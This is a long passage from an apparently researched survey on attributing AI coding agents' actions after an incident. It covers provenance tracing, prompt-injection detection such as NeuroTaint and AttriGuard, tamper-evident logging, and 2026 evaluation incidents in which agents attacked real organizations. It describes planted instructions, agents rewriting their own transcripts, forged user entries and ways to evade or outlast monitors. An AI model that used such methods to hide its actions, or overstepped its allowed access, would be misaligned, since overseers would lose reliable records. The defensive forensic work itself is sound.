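Bao and colleagues tried two similar cases. In one, an agent scheduled a malicious job with cron, and AgentLoupe linked the job's later network connection to the original request. In the other, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of guidance for coding agents, and an agent followed it in a later session. AgentLoupe gave the later session a new label to keep the two sessions' events separate, and recorded a link between the sessions.

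The label is less precise than a tool-call number. In the first case, all five exchanges with the model belonged to one chain and shared one label. The labels can also spread too far, much as Agent-Warden's marks do. AgentLoupe can let labels expire, but a five-hour limit would have erased the link between the morning's script and the afternoon's deletion.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a software layer that runs agents and records each link as it happens, from the model call through the tool to the resulting operation, so the links don't have to be inferred. However, the records cover only work inside the layer, and Dana's release would have run outside it.

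### What nobody has measured

Bao and colleagues say they have not measured how often AgentLoupe makes false links or misses true ones. The published tests of AgentSight and ExecWeave don't show these error rates for real agent sessions either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing agents' actions and evidence, including 26 benchmarks and datasets. None of the benchmarks tested the complete chain of provenance.

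Each session in the ACE collection has both a transcript and a system call trace, but King and colleagues labeled whole sessions rather than individual system calls. The data therefore can't show whether a method matched a process to the right tool call.

Identifiers passed from the agent to its processes could provide the missing ground truth. Researchers could run an agent with tracing turned on, save the TRACEPARENT value for each new process, and hide these values from the matching method. Comparing the method's links with the hidden values would give its error rate for shell commands. A person would need to work on the same machine during the test, because otherwise there would be few similar commands to confuse with the agent's.

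### Remote tools and agents

An identifier can reach another machine if the request includes it. The Model Context Protocol has a convention for putting trace identifiers in a request's metadata. When tracing is on, Claude Code also sends the identifier in the header of requests to remote tools, although by default it doesn't if the user sends model requests through a custom proxy. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support* describes a similar feature that places an application's record of handling a tool call inside the agent's record of that call.

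The remote operator still has to save the identifier. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* page, the protocol's Ruby library passes the identifiers through unchanged but leaves the developer to connect them to a tracing system. If a remote tool had deleted Dana's archive from a storage service, she would need the operator's help to find the process that did it.

When the provider runs the whole agent, the user's laptop may have no useful system record. Telemetry settings on a user's device don't apply to Claude Code's cloud sessions, so an organization has to configure them centrally. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes a dashboard that shows each step of an agent's turn, with its inputs, outputs, duration and status. This tracing is on by default, which helps after an incident. But the records resemble a transcript, so if the agent ran a script, they would show the tool call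 and the output it returned, but not necessarily the files the script opened.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in which nothing linked the two sides. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in an evaluation it was running. The attack traffic had no standard identifier that could have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

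## Tracing an agent's action to an instruction

Suppose an investigator has matched the writing of clean.sh to a tool call in the agent's transcript. The match identifies the executing process and the initiating actor, but not the instructing party. Dana may have asked for a script that deletes old files, the agent may have come up with the idea itself, or planted text in a file may have led the agent to write the script. The system calls would look the same in all three cases, so the investigator has to examine what the agent was told and what it read.

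### What an assistant leaves on disk

To learn which traces an agent leaves, Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual Linux machine and saved an image of the disk before and after each action, such as setting up the program or sending it a request. They compared successive images to see which files each action had created, changed, renamed or deleted. They then filtered out the machine's background activity and checked the remaining files against their inputs.

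The most detailed trace was the session transcript, which often includes some of the model's reasoning as well as the messages and tool calls. Other files hold the agent's long-term notes, its scheduled jobs and older versions of its settings. Telegram messages can include the sender's name and account number, which matters if someone other than the owner can write to the agent.

An investigator can use these files to trace a tool call back to a user's message, a saved note, a scheduled job or the agent's own earlier reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert then place the action on their scale of user instruction, which has four classes:

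| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Directly instructed by the user | Dana writes "delete build/old.log", and the agent deletes it |
| Derived from an ambiguous instruction | Dana writes "tidy the build scripts", and the agent adds clean.sh |
| Initiated by the agent | The agent emails Dana's colleague about the build, which no request covered |
| Indeterminate | The agent deleted a file, but the transcript is gone |

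The scale measures only the user's part in an action, so it has no class for actions caused by planted text. An investigator might wrongly file such an action under "initiated by the agent". The same mistake is possible with scheduled jobs, because a job that runs at night with no message before it may result from a request Dana made weeks earlier.

Gruber and Hilgert found several gaps in the record. One is that OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours when its logger starts. Those logs can show which tools the model had available, so if Dana didn't notice the missing archive until after a weekend, that information would probably be gone.

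OpenClaw also doesn't store the exact context it sends to the model. It assembles the context from the conversation, notes and project files, all of which may change before anyone investigates. The transcript records what the agent read or wrote through its own tools, but not changes Dana made to those files in her editor. A monitor like AgentSight, which copies each request before encryption, could preserve the exact context if it was already running.

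The transcript includes only the reasoning that the model's provider chose to return. For leading models such as Claude and Gemini, the provider returns a summary and an encrypted version that the investigator can't read.

The most misleading gap concerns subagents, helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task. OpenClaw records the main agent's prompt to a subagent under the role "user". Suppose Dana's agent had worked this way and told a subagent to "write a script that deletes old archives from /srv". An investigator who opened only the subagent's transcript would conclude that Dana had instructed it directly. They could find the mistake by checking the main agent's transcript, which records the tool call that started the subagent.

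### Following outside text through context and memory

Even a complete transcript doesn't show which of the things the agent read affected its actions. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for this influence after a run has ended. It treats the results of some tools, such as web searches, as untrusted sources and checks whether any of them influenced a later tool call with outside effects, such as sending an email or running code.

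NeuroTaint builds a provenance graph whose nodes are tool calls, not processes. When the agent saves untrusted material to its memory, NeuroTaint saves a label with it, and restores the label when a later session retrieves the material. For each consequential call, it then compares the call's arguments with every source that could have reached it, using four tests in order:

1. Does a random code that NeuroTaint added to the source appear in the arguments?
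2. Do the two texts share enough wording?
3. Are their meanings similar, according to a model that turns text into lists of numbers?
4. Is any short passage of the source similar in meaning, even if the whole document isn't?

If all four fail, the source may still have determined which tool the agent chose. NeuroTaint replaces the source with neutral text such as "No relevant information found" and prompts a second language model to predict whether the agent would still have made the call, so a "no" is not an experimental result.

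Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, the outside text was meant to influence the final action. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, which mainly checks whether there is a path from an untrusted source to a consequential tool. NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. The table shows how many scenarios each system judged correctly, overall and in four of the groups.

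| Scenarios | Number | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source affects which action the agent takes | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Source affects a later session or another agent | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Source and action both present, no influence | 140 | 139 | 46 |
| Source and action on the same topic, no influence | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| All 400 | 400 | 371 | 202 |

The fourth row is a small group, but it matters most for Dana because nearly everything an agent reads and writes in a coding session concerns the same project. The README the agent read in turn 2 and the script it wrote in turn 9 both concern old build output in /srv, so NeuroTaint would probably link them, correctly. It would probably also link the script to any other file about old build output that the agent had opened and ignored.

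A correct link would still not show who gave the instruction. In their survey of agent tracing, Wang and colleagues distinguish influence from support, because a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. NeuroTaint looks for influence from outside text and doesn't test whether the user's request covered the action. The README could have influenced clean.sh whether or not Dana wanted a cleanup script.

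*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes another method of finding the saved note or tool result that drove an action, but tests it on only eight agent runs.

### Replaying a decision with the outside text weakened

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to block prompt injection while an agent works. Before each tool call, the system asks the same model to choose again, with the outside text rewritten to keep its information but remove its instructions. This tests by experiment whether instructions in the outside text led to the call, which NeuroTaint leaves to a judge's opinion.

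Let *H* be everything in the agent's context, and *H*<sub>0</sub> the same context with the commanding force of outside text removed. He and colleagues define the control effect of the outside text on a call *c* as

CE(*c*) = ln P(*c* | *H*) − ln P(*c* | *H*<sub>0</sub>).

If the agent makes a call 90% of the time in the original context and 80% of the time in the weakened one, the control effect is about 0.1, and the user's request is enough to explain the call. If the rate in the weakened context is 3% instead, the control effect is 3.4, and the outside text probably caused the call.

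Commercial models often don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison with a single rerun:

1. It keeps the user's request and the agent's earlier actions exactly as they were. If the agent started again from the beginning, small harmless differences would add up and obscure the effect of the outside text.
2. It rewrites the outside text with a language model. Structured data becomes plain sentences, and "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." A stricter setting also weakens stated justifications.
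3. It asks the agent's model for its next action in the rewritten context.
4. It lets the original call run if the new answer includes the same tool with the same arguments. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. If the tool is missing from the new answer, AttriGuard blocks the call.

The main test used 882 combinations of a user task and an attack, each with four standard wordings of the planted text. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out up to 33% of the attacks, depending on the wording. With AttriGuard, it carried out none, but the average time per task rose from 11 to 32 seconds.

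He and colleagues also let an automated attacker that knew the defence try up to 200 versions of the planted text on each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 4 cases with Gemini and 6 with Llama 3.3. All the successful attacks were meant to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker could phrase this as a hint that the site had more information, which an agent doing research might reasonably follow without any command.

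False alarms are likely to build up in long tasks. If each legitimate call had an independent 99% chance of passing the rerun, a task with 18 calls would have a 17% chance of at least one false alarm. He et al. report a drop of roughly 20% in Llama's success on travel tasks, which can take that many calls.

An investigator could run the same test after an incident if somebody had saved the full context. But AttriGuard has only two possible answers, "supported by the user's intent" and "driven by outside text", so an agent's own bad idea would normally get the first label. The test also wouldn't detect the README's role in Dana's case. The rewritten README would still include the fact that old build output goes in /srv, and the agent could write the same script from that fact. The investigator would have to remove the fact to find out whether it mattered.

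Two further limits apply to coding agents. He and colleagues expect the method to work less well on code, where information and commands can be hard to separate. They also exclude cases where the user tells the agent to follow instructions in outside text, as in "Complete the to-do list in this file". If a stranger had added an item to that list, either the stranger or Dana could reasonably be called the instructing party.

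### Whether the stated reasons were the real ones

An investigator might find a seemingly easier answer in the transcript by taking the agent's stated reasoning as the cause. For example, before it wrote clean.sh, the agent may have reasoned, "The README puts old build output in /srv, so the script should clear it."

Research gives reason for caution about relying on a model's stated reasoning, which may omit information the model used. In a standard test, researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether a model that relied on the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen, Benton and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, in which reasoning models mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time.

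The absence of a reason is therefore weak evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that the README did or did not influence the script, and that an agent mentions a real influence 20% of the time and never mentions a false one. If the reasoning doesn't mention the README, the probability that it mattered falls only from 50% to 44%:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44.

The 20% figure comes from tests with hints planted in the questions, and the rate may be quite different for coding agents. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that different measures of whether reasoning is faithful can give different results on the same data, so no single percentage can be applied to Dana's agent.

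An agent's stated reason for an action is better evidence than no stated reason, but it can be wrong. He and colleagues warn that an agent influenced by planted text can invent a justification for a malicious action. Even without an attack, a document in the transcript may support an action that didn't depend on it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports that agents sometimes still took an action after researchers withheld the decisive evidence for it.

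In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated reasoning causes its answer. They looked for concepts that were active inside the model both when it reasoned and when it answered directly, then suppressed them and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They concluded that a resemblance between the reasoning and the answer isn't enough to show that the reasoning caused the answer.

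Investigators can run a simpler test from outside by editing the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) presents a system that does this automatically. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had misled the model. A full investigation cost $1 to $2.

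They also tested whether a model has special knowledge of why it acts. They trained two small models on data about their own and each other's behaviour, to predict how edits to a prompt would change that behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could. Larger models may differ, but if Dana asks her agent "Why did you do that?", the answer may be no more than a plausible guess. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity also gave no better predictions than reading the transcript alone.

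Stated reasons are still useful as leads. The sentence about the README gives the investigator something specific to remove from the context in a rerun.

### Rerunning a model that varies

A rerun may produce a different action even when the request is the same. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated a request for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. They attribute these differences to random choices by the model, small changes in the assembled context, and outside services that respond differently. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, adds that hosted models can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because providers process requests in batches of different sizes.

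*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents' tool use varies when they repeat a task. Six models did 19 tasks ten times each, using simulated tools that always responded the same way. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments given to them. The similarity of the arguments was 0.52 for deliberately ambiguous requests and 0.72 for the other tasks.

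Dana's case combines both problems. Her request was ambiguous, and the harm came from an argument, the deletion pattern in the script's text. Most of the variation in Yagubyan's tests was harmless, such as a differently worded search, but a difference of a few characters in a deletion pattern can determine whether an archive is deleted. A single rerun that produced a safe script would therefore do little to explain why the first one was dangerous.

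Some tools avoid the variation by storing the model's replies. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that returns the recorded reply whenever a request matches one in its log. This reproduces what happened, but an investigator who edits the request has no recorded reply to use. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with stored tool results, because a rerun agent may make a tool call that the original never made. To test whether part of a request caused an action, the investigator needs new replies from the model. *NovaFabric* (2026) warns that hosted models change, so rerunning a prompt a month later is a new experiment.

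Repeated reruns can cope with randomness, though not with a model that has changed. Suppose an investigator has the exact context from turn 9 and the same model, and reruns the turn 30 times under each of four conditions. The (invented) results count the scripts that would have deleted the archive:

| Change to the context | Dangerous scripts |
|---|---|
| None | 18 of 30 |
| README's line about /srv removed | 1 of 30 |
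| The same line rewritten as a neutral report | 17 of 30 |
| "Tidy" changed to "discuss" in Dana's request | 0 of 30 |

The second row shows that the README's line mattered, and the third shows that it mattered as information rather than as a command. The fourth shows that Dana's wording mattered too. That result would be unsurprising, because Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* that changing a verb such as "write" to "discuss" reliably determined whether a model called a tool. The first row suggests that chance also played a part, since the model avoided the mistake in 12 of 30 runs with the same information.

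These are rates, while the dispute concerns one script. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the rate of dangerous scripts with the line and *p*<sub>0</sub> the rate without it. Given that the script was dangerous, the probability that it would have been safe without the line is at least

(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / *p*<sub>1</sub> = (18/30 − 1/30) / (18/30) = 17/18 ≈ 94%.

With only 30 runs per row, the true rate could be about 42% to 75% with the line and about 1% to 17% without it, so the 94% is uncertain too.

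The investigator also has to choose the correct turn to examine. Shah notes that an agent usually decides on a harmful action before the step where it carries the action out. If Dana's agent had written "clear everything under /srv" in a plan at turn 7, that sentence would still be in the context at turn 9, so removing the README's line would change little. AttriGuard has the same weakness in principle, because it leaves the agent's earlier words in place.

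Shah's method samples a new choice at each step in turn, lets the agent continue from there, and picks the latest step at which a new choice still clearly changes the outcome. It found the right step in an artificial example with a known answer. Shah cites an accuracy of about 14% for language models that try to pick the step by reading the transcript. The method doesn't cover real tools with side effects, so Dana's investigator would need a copy of her project and a harmless stand-in for the archive.

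### Who asked for the deletion

The writing of clean.sh belongs in the second class of Gruber and Hilgert's scale because the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction. The scale classifies an agent's actions, so it doesn't cover the deletion, which Dana initiated by typing "make release". The deletion's instructing party remains "nobody identifiable", but one more record could change that.

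| What the investigator also finds | Writing of clean.sh | Instructing party for the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Derived from an ambiguous instruction | Nobody identifiable |
| A message from Dana: "empty /srv at every release" | Directly instructed | Dana |
| A note Dana saved earlier: "never touch /srv" | Derived from an ambiguous instruction, but against a standing one | Nobody identifiable |
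| Planted text telling the agent to delete archives, and reruns that are safe without it | Outside the four classes | Whoever planted the text |
| No transcript at all | Indeterminate | Nobody identifiable |

The message in the second row would make Dana the instructing party even if she had forgotten that the archive was in /srv. Planted text alone would not be enough for the fourth row, since the agent might have ignored that text and made the same mistake because of the README. The context from turn 9 is the most valuable record to save because the reruns need it.

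Measuring each party's causal share would not replace this classification. Shah has a second method for failures that occur only when two steps go wrong, and in a test it gave the steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45. The deletion likewise needed both the agent's script and Dana's release. An equal split would fairly describe the causes, but it would not show that neither the agent nor Dana had asked for the archive to be deleted.

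Better records could reduce the ambiguity. *Agent libOS* can store limits on what a task may affect, and it records each intended operation before carrying it out, along with any human approval. If Dana's task had been limited to her project folder, the record would show that /srv was outside it. The deletion would still have run outside the software, but an investigator would have evidence from before the dispute that "tidy the build scripts" did not cover customer data.

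## Tampering with and evading the record

A transcript, a system log or a stored task limit is good evidence only if it is complete and nobody has changed it. An intruder may want to change it, and so may the parties to a dispute. Dana might blame the agent for a file she deleted herself, or use the agent for something she doesn't want traced to her. An agent that follows planted text may have instructions to hide what it did, and the company that sells the agent may prefer that the user be blamed.

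### Who can change each record

| Record | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| The agent's transcript | Dana, the agent and any program running under her account |
| The audit log on the laptop | Anyone with administrator rights |
| A copy of the audit log on a company server | The server's administrators |
| The model provider's record of requests | The provider |

Many developers have administrator rights on their own laptops. If Dana does, she could change both records stored on hers, and so could an agent that managed to use her rights. Neither could easily reach the copies stored elsewhere.

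The transcript is the record most exposed to tampering. Li and colleagues, who compared agents with operating systems, found that Claude Code and Codex CLI rewrote their own transcripts when their permission checks were off. When reopening a saved session, both agents and Gemini CLI accepted a forged entry as a message from the user.

If someone added such an entry under Dana's name, with the text "empty /srv at every release", an investigator who had only the transcript would conclude that she gave the instruction to delete the archive.

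The system record offers a partial check on the transcript, because the transcript is a file. If a text editor wrote to it at 16:10, the provenance graph would contain that write. A change by the agent program would be harder to notice, since the program writes to the transcript throughout every session and most collectors don't record the data written.

### What a hash chain reveals

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from some data. Changing the data almost certainly changes the hash, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible. In the log described in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorizing agents' actions, each entry has a sequence number *i*. Its hash *h*<sub>*i*</sub> covers the entry's contents *e*<sub>*i*</sub>, its number and the previous entry's hash:

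*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = H(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *i*, *e*<sub>*i*</sub>).

Dana's four log lines would form a chain like this one, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Number | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent writes clean.sh | 0000 | a3f1 |
| 2 | chmod makes clean.sh executable | a3f1 | 7c20 |
| 3 | Dana's shell starts make | 7c20 | e95b |
| 4 | rm deletes the archive | e95b | 41d8 |

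Suppose someone edits entry 1 so that Dana's editor appears to have written the script. The new contents no longer produce the hash a3f1. If they replace that hash too, it no longer matches the a3f1 stored in entry 2. Either mismatch shows that the log changed and roughly where, but not who changed it or what the entry used to contain.

If entry 2 is missing, the numbers jump from 1 to 3, and entry 3 contains a hash that matches no remaining entry. The gap shows that there was an entry 2, but not what it contained or why it is gone.

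Someone who controls the whole log can defeat both checks by recalculating every hash after an edit. They can also delete entry 4 undetected, because the first three entries are a valid chain on their own. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, recommends keeping the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere else. Storing "4 entries, ending in 41d8" on a machine that neither Dana nor the agent controls would expose both changes.

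A chain can't reveal an event that was never recorded in it. If the collector had missed the agent's write at 09:14:07, chmod would be entry 1, and the three remaining entries would pass every check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a tamper-evident log for agents but explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, treats completeness as a separate question from integrity, to be tested by comparing the log with a record that the agent doesn't write.

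A lost event leaves a gap in the numbering only if it was numbered before it was lost. If the kernel numbers each event as it happens, a later loss is visible, but if the program that writes to disk assigns the numbers, events lost before reaching that program leave no gap.

### Between the event and a safe entry

A log entry is vulnerable to tampering until it reaches a place where nobody on the machine can change it. In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar measured this delay for several loggers. Under heavy load, it was between 1 and 10 seconds for the Linux audit service and Sysdig, and close to 100 milliseconds for eAudit. But laptops are idle for much of the day, and on a nearly idle machine eAudit's average delay rose to almost 10 seconds, because an idle processor core could hold a partly filled batch of entries for a long time. The fastest published attacks they tried needed only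 8 to 15 milliseconds to gain administrator rights and stop the logger.

*HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) shortened the delay with a separate storage device. The device accepts new entries from the computer, but only a remote administrator with the right key can change or delete old ones. The kernel waits until the device has received every entry so far before it runs any of 11 kinds of system call, including those that start a program. Entries for other calls arrive within 15 milliseconds. In Dana's case, the device would have the entry for the start of rm before rm ran, and the entry for the deletion at most 15 milliseconds after it happened.

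The prototype cost $120, but it remained a research project, and Microsoft archived the code of Ahmad and colleagues in August 2025.

Gandhi and colleagues' OmniLog removes the remaining delay by copying each entry, before the call proceeds, into memory that the operating system can't reach. Mishra and Sekar's WinSeal needs no special hardware. It speeds up eAudit's delivery of entries and sends them to a remote server.

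| System | Delay before an entry is safe | Slowdown | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardLog | None for 11 kinds of call, up to 15 ms for the rest | 6.3% | A separate device and a modified kernel |
| OmniLog | None | 3.2% to 3.6% | Trusted software running beneath the operating system |
| WinSeal | 0.7 to 5 ms | 9.5%, or 15% with tamper detection | A connection to a remote server |

The slowdowns come from different workloads, and WinSeal's was especially heavy, so they don't show which system is fastest.

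Laptops are often offline, and WinSeal then has to store its entries locally. To protect them, it computes a tag for each entry with a new secret key and erases the old key. Someone who took over Dana's laptop at noon could find the current key but couldn't work out the morning's keys from it. They could delete the morning's entries, but they couldn't alter them without detection. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing* describes a similar protection that seals a Linux system's journal at regular intervals.

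In older designs, one lost entry made it impossible to verify any that followed. WinSeal picks the key by the entry's sequence number, so verification can continue after a gap. Ordinary event loss remains a serious problem, because even an unbroken seal is of little use on a log that is missing most of its events. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) report that their own system, Nitro, lost almost nothing, while the systems they compared it with lost 31% to 98% of events.

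HardLog, OmniLog and WinSeal are designed to resist attackers who don't yet control the operating system. Ahmad and colleagues exclude physical attacks, and Gandhi and colleagues assume that the employee using the machine can't change its security settings. Neither assumption is safe if Dana owns the laptop, because she could turn off logging before doing something she meant to blame on the agent. HardLog would at least preserve a record of her starting the program she used to turn it off. An employer that manages the laptop and withholds administrator rights can rely on these systems much more.

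### Events that no entry records

Even a perfectly protected log contains only the events that its rules select. Gandhi and colleagues compared seven sets of audit rules, from security standards, Microsoft and earlier research, with 164 published attacks on the Linux kernel. On average, the rule sets covered about 10% to 15% of the system calls in an attack, and five of the seven recorded nothing for more than 40% of the attacks. Rules for attribution would also have to cover ordinary writes to project files, which there is little reason to record when looking for intruders.

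A second record, kept by someone else, can expose an omission. *Hearsay* (2026) describes a method that relies on an agent program having to contact its model. A separate process logs every request and reply where the agent program can't change them, and software compares this log with the transcript. An entry that appears only in the log was left out of the transcript, and one that appears only in the transcript was invented or rewritten.

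This would catch the forged message about /srv. If the forger also reopened the session, the agent program would send the message to the model and the outside log would include it, but with a timestamp from after the agent wrote clean.sh. The method can't show whether what the agent wrote was true.

An investigator can compare the transcript with the system log in the same way. If Dana had added an invented tool call to blame the agent for the deletion, the system log would contain no matching process among the agent's descendants. But the process could also be missing because the collector lost the event, so the comparison depends on how reliably the collector records events.

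Zhao uses an invented example to show how an agent's own log can lead someone to blame a person wrongly. A firm says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from a user named Alvarez, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of an approval. Zhao concludes only that the agent's interface logged a confirmation under Alvarez's account, which doesn't show what Alvarez understood or intended. The missing approval counts as evidence only if the server's log is complete for that period. For another email, the firm had lost an hour of the server's log while moving its storage, so Zhao leaves open whether a person approved it.

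*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's software, the agent and any outside service each keep their own records, linked by shared identifiers. It calls for storing the records separately from the agent, because an agent's own record can't by itself convince a third party.

### Accidental gaps

Many gaps in the record have innocent causes. In *Minding the Gap*, Kimm, Mishra and Sekar examined a widely used DARPA dataset, the most complete of its kind they had seen, and found about 159,000 files and 11,600 processes that the log didn't identify. Often the logger had started after a program opened a file, so later entries contained only a temporary number, not the file's name. Slight clock differences between processor cores can also put events in the wrong order.

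Kimm and colleagues also found false links in provenance graphs. If one program writes to a terminal and another reads from it, a graph may connect the two even though no data passed between them. Dana and her agent shared the terminal pts0, so this error could falsely link them. Kimm and colleagues' system, Improv, queries the kernel for the missing details while the log is being written, with 2.4% more overhead than eAudit.

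An ordinary crash can also look like tampering. Ahmad and colleagues note that a crash can destroy the latest entries or tags in memory, which makes a tamper-evident log fail its check.

The pattern of missing entries helps an investigator tell accidental loss from deliberate removal. Suppose the collector loses 1 entry in 1,000 at random, and the investigator initially puts the probability that somebody removed the record of the agent's write at 1 in 1,000. If that record is missing, accidental loss and deliberate removal are about equally likely. But if the collector lost 90% of all entries in that minute, the probability of deliberate removal is only about 0.1%.

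How likely tampering was to begin with matters just as much. Ahmad and colleagues cite a figure that 72% of attack investigations found evidence of log tampering, but that figure covers intruders, not users and their agents. Mishra and Sekar warn that an attacker without special privileges could overload a machine so that it drops log entries, making a deliberate gap look accidental.

Even a clearly deliberate gap in the record doesn't show who made it. The agent could remove the entry for its write to hide its part in the deletion, but Dana could also remove that entry to make it look as if the agent had done so.

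### Actions made to look ordinary

An accurate log can still mislead if one party imitates another. Xiao and colleagues found that real attackers may already be active when monitoring begins, in which case a detector learns to treat their behavior as normal. On two real-world attacks, the five detectors they tested averaged AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.57, little better than chance.

A classifier that separates agents from people would be easier to fool, because each can imitate the other's pace and habits. This makes pace and habits weak evidence in a dispute.

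Process lineage is stronger evidence because the kernel records it however fast anyone works. To pass off her own deletion as the agent's, Dana would need a matching transcript, process lineage and provider's log.

The user could more simply ask the agent to delete the file. All the records would then correctly show the agent as the initiating actor, so an investigator who stopped there would miss her part. Her request would still be in the transcript, and probably in the provider's log, which would identify her as the instructing party. If she had put the request in a project file to make it look like text planted by a stranger, the provenance graph might show that her own editor wrote the file.

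### When the kernel or the sensor fails

A monitor that distinguishes an agent's actions from its user's has to rely on some part of the machine. For Agent-Warden, Cui and colleagues trust the kernel, including eBPF, and the privileged program that loads the monitor, but not the agent program. Other eBPF monitors depend on the same parts. They also need the sensor to keep running, but someone with administrator rights can stop it.

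An attacker who controls the kernel can suppress or invent log entries, so new entries can't be trusted. Ahmad et al. and Gandhi et al. therefore promise to protect only what the system logged before the attacker took control. The table shows what evidence would be left in Dana's case.

| Failure | What the investigator can still use |
|---|---|
| The sensor stops at noon | The morning's entries, and any other records of the afternoon |
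| An attacker controls the kernel from noon | Entries that had left the laptop or reached protected storage by then, and records on other machines |
| An attacker controlled the kernel before logging began | Only records on other machines |

If the failure came at noon, the morning's entries could still prove that the agent wrote clean.sh, but not who started the release at 14:52. A "make release" line in the shell history would be weak evidence because any program running under Dana's account could have added it.

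If a sensor sent a numbered "still running" message to a server every minute, missing messages would show when it had stopped. But an attacker in control of the kernel could keep sending the messages after the sensor stopped.

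## Using the records after an incident

Investigators have to work with whatever records survive. In 2026 they did so on a large scale, after models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organizations' computers during security tests. Both investigations followed roughly the order that would suit Dana's archive: save the records, choose the period to search, trace back from the harm, match the agent's log to system events, look for an instruction, and decide how firmly to state the result.

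### Saving the records

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the model Claude had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open, and Claude attacked real organizations. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23 and stopped all such tests the same day. It found three incidents, and the two victims it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. They may well have had logs but had no reason to search them, so discovering the incidents depended on the transcripts Anthropic had kept.

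Dana noticed her loss within the hour, but by 15:20 she had repaired clean.sh, which changed an important piece of evidence. The system record shows that her editor wrote to the file, but it doesn't show what the file contained before. The agent's version is probably still in the transcript, inside the tool call that wrote it. Her investigator should copy the transcript first, before anyone reopens the session and the agent program adds to it. The investigator should then copy the logs that the software soon deletes, make an image of the whole disk, and give a hash of each copy to someone other than Dana.

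*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (2026), by security researchers at OpenAnalysis, describes an intruder who took over a server and used it to attack other companies. The victim copied the intruder's working folder before cleaning the machine, which preserved full session logs from Claude Code and Codex, including the intruder's prompts. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*, the intruder set high-level goals and the agents worked out the technical steps. An agent was therefore the initiating actor for many commands, and the instructing party was whoever typed the prompts.

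### Choosing the period

For Dana's archive, the search could start at 09:12:40, when she launched the agent, and end when the investigator copied the records. If the trace leads to something older, such as a note saved in an earlier session, the search has to start earlier.

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs, and the earliest incident it found was from April. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic reported that the review had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident from January, three months earlier. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

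The search found all four incidents again, which is reassuring but isn't a strong test. Even a search with an independent 47% chance of finding each incident would find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search.

### Tracing the harm to an agent

On July 16, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had reached its internal systems. From more than 17,000 events in its own records, the company concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model the system used or who was running it.

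OpenAI began a separate investigation on July 19, after an alert about its own research systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, nothing at that point suggested a link to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from an outside storage account that OpenAI's agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

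None of these matches would prove much alone. For example, the storage account's password had been exposed on the internet, so someone else could have used it. But the matches came from records that two organizations kept independently, and OpenAI could compare them with its agents' transcripts.

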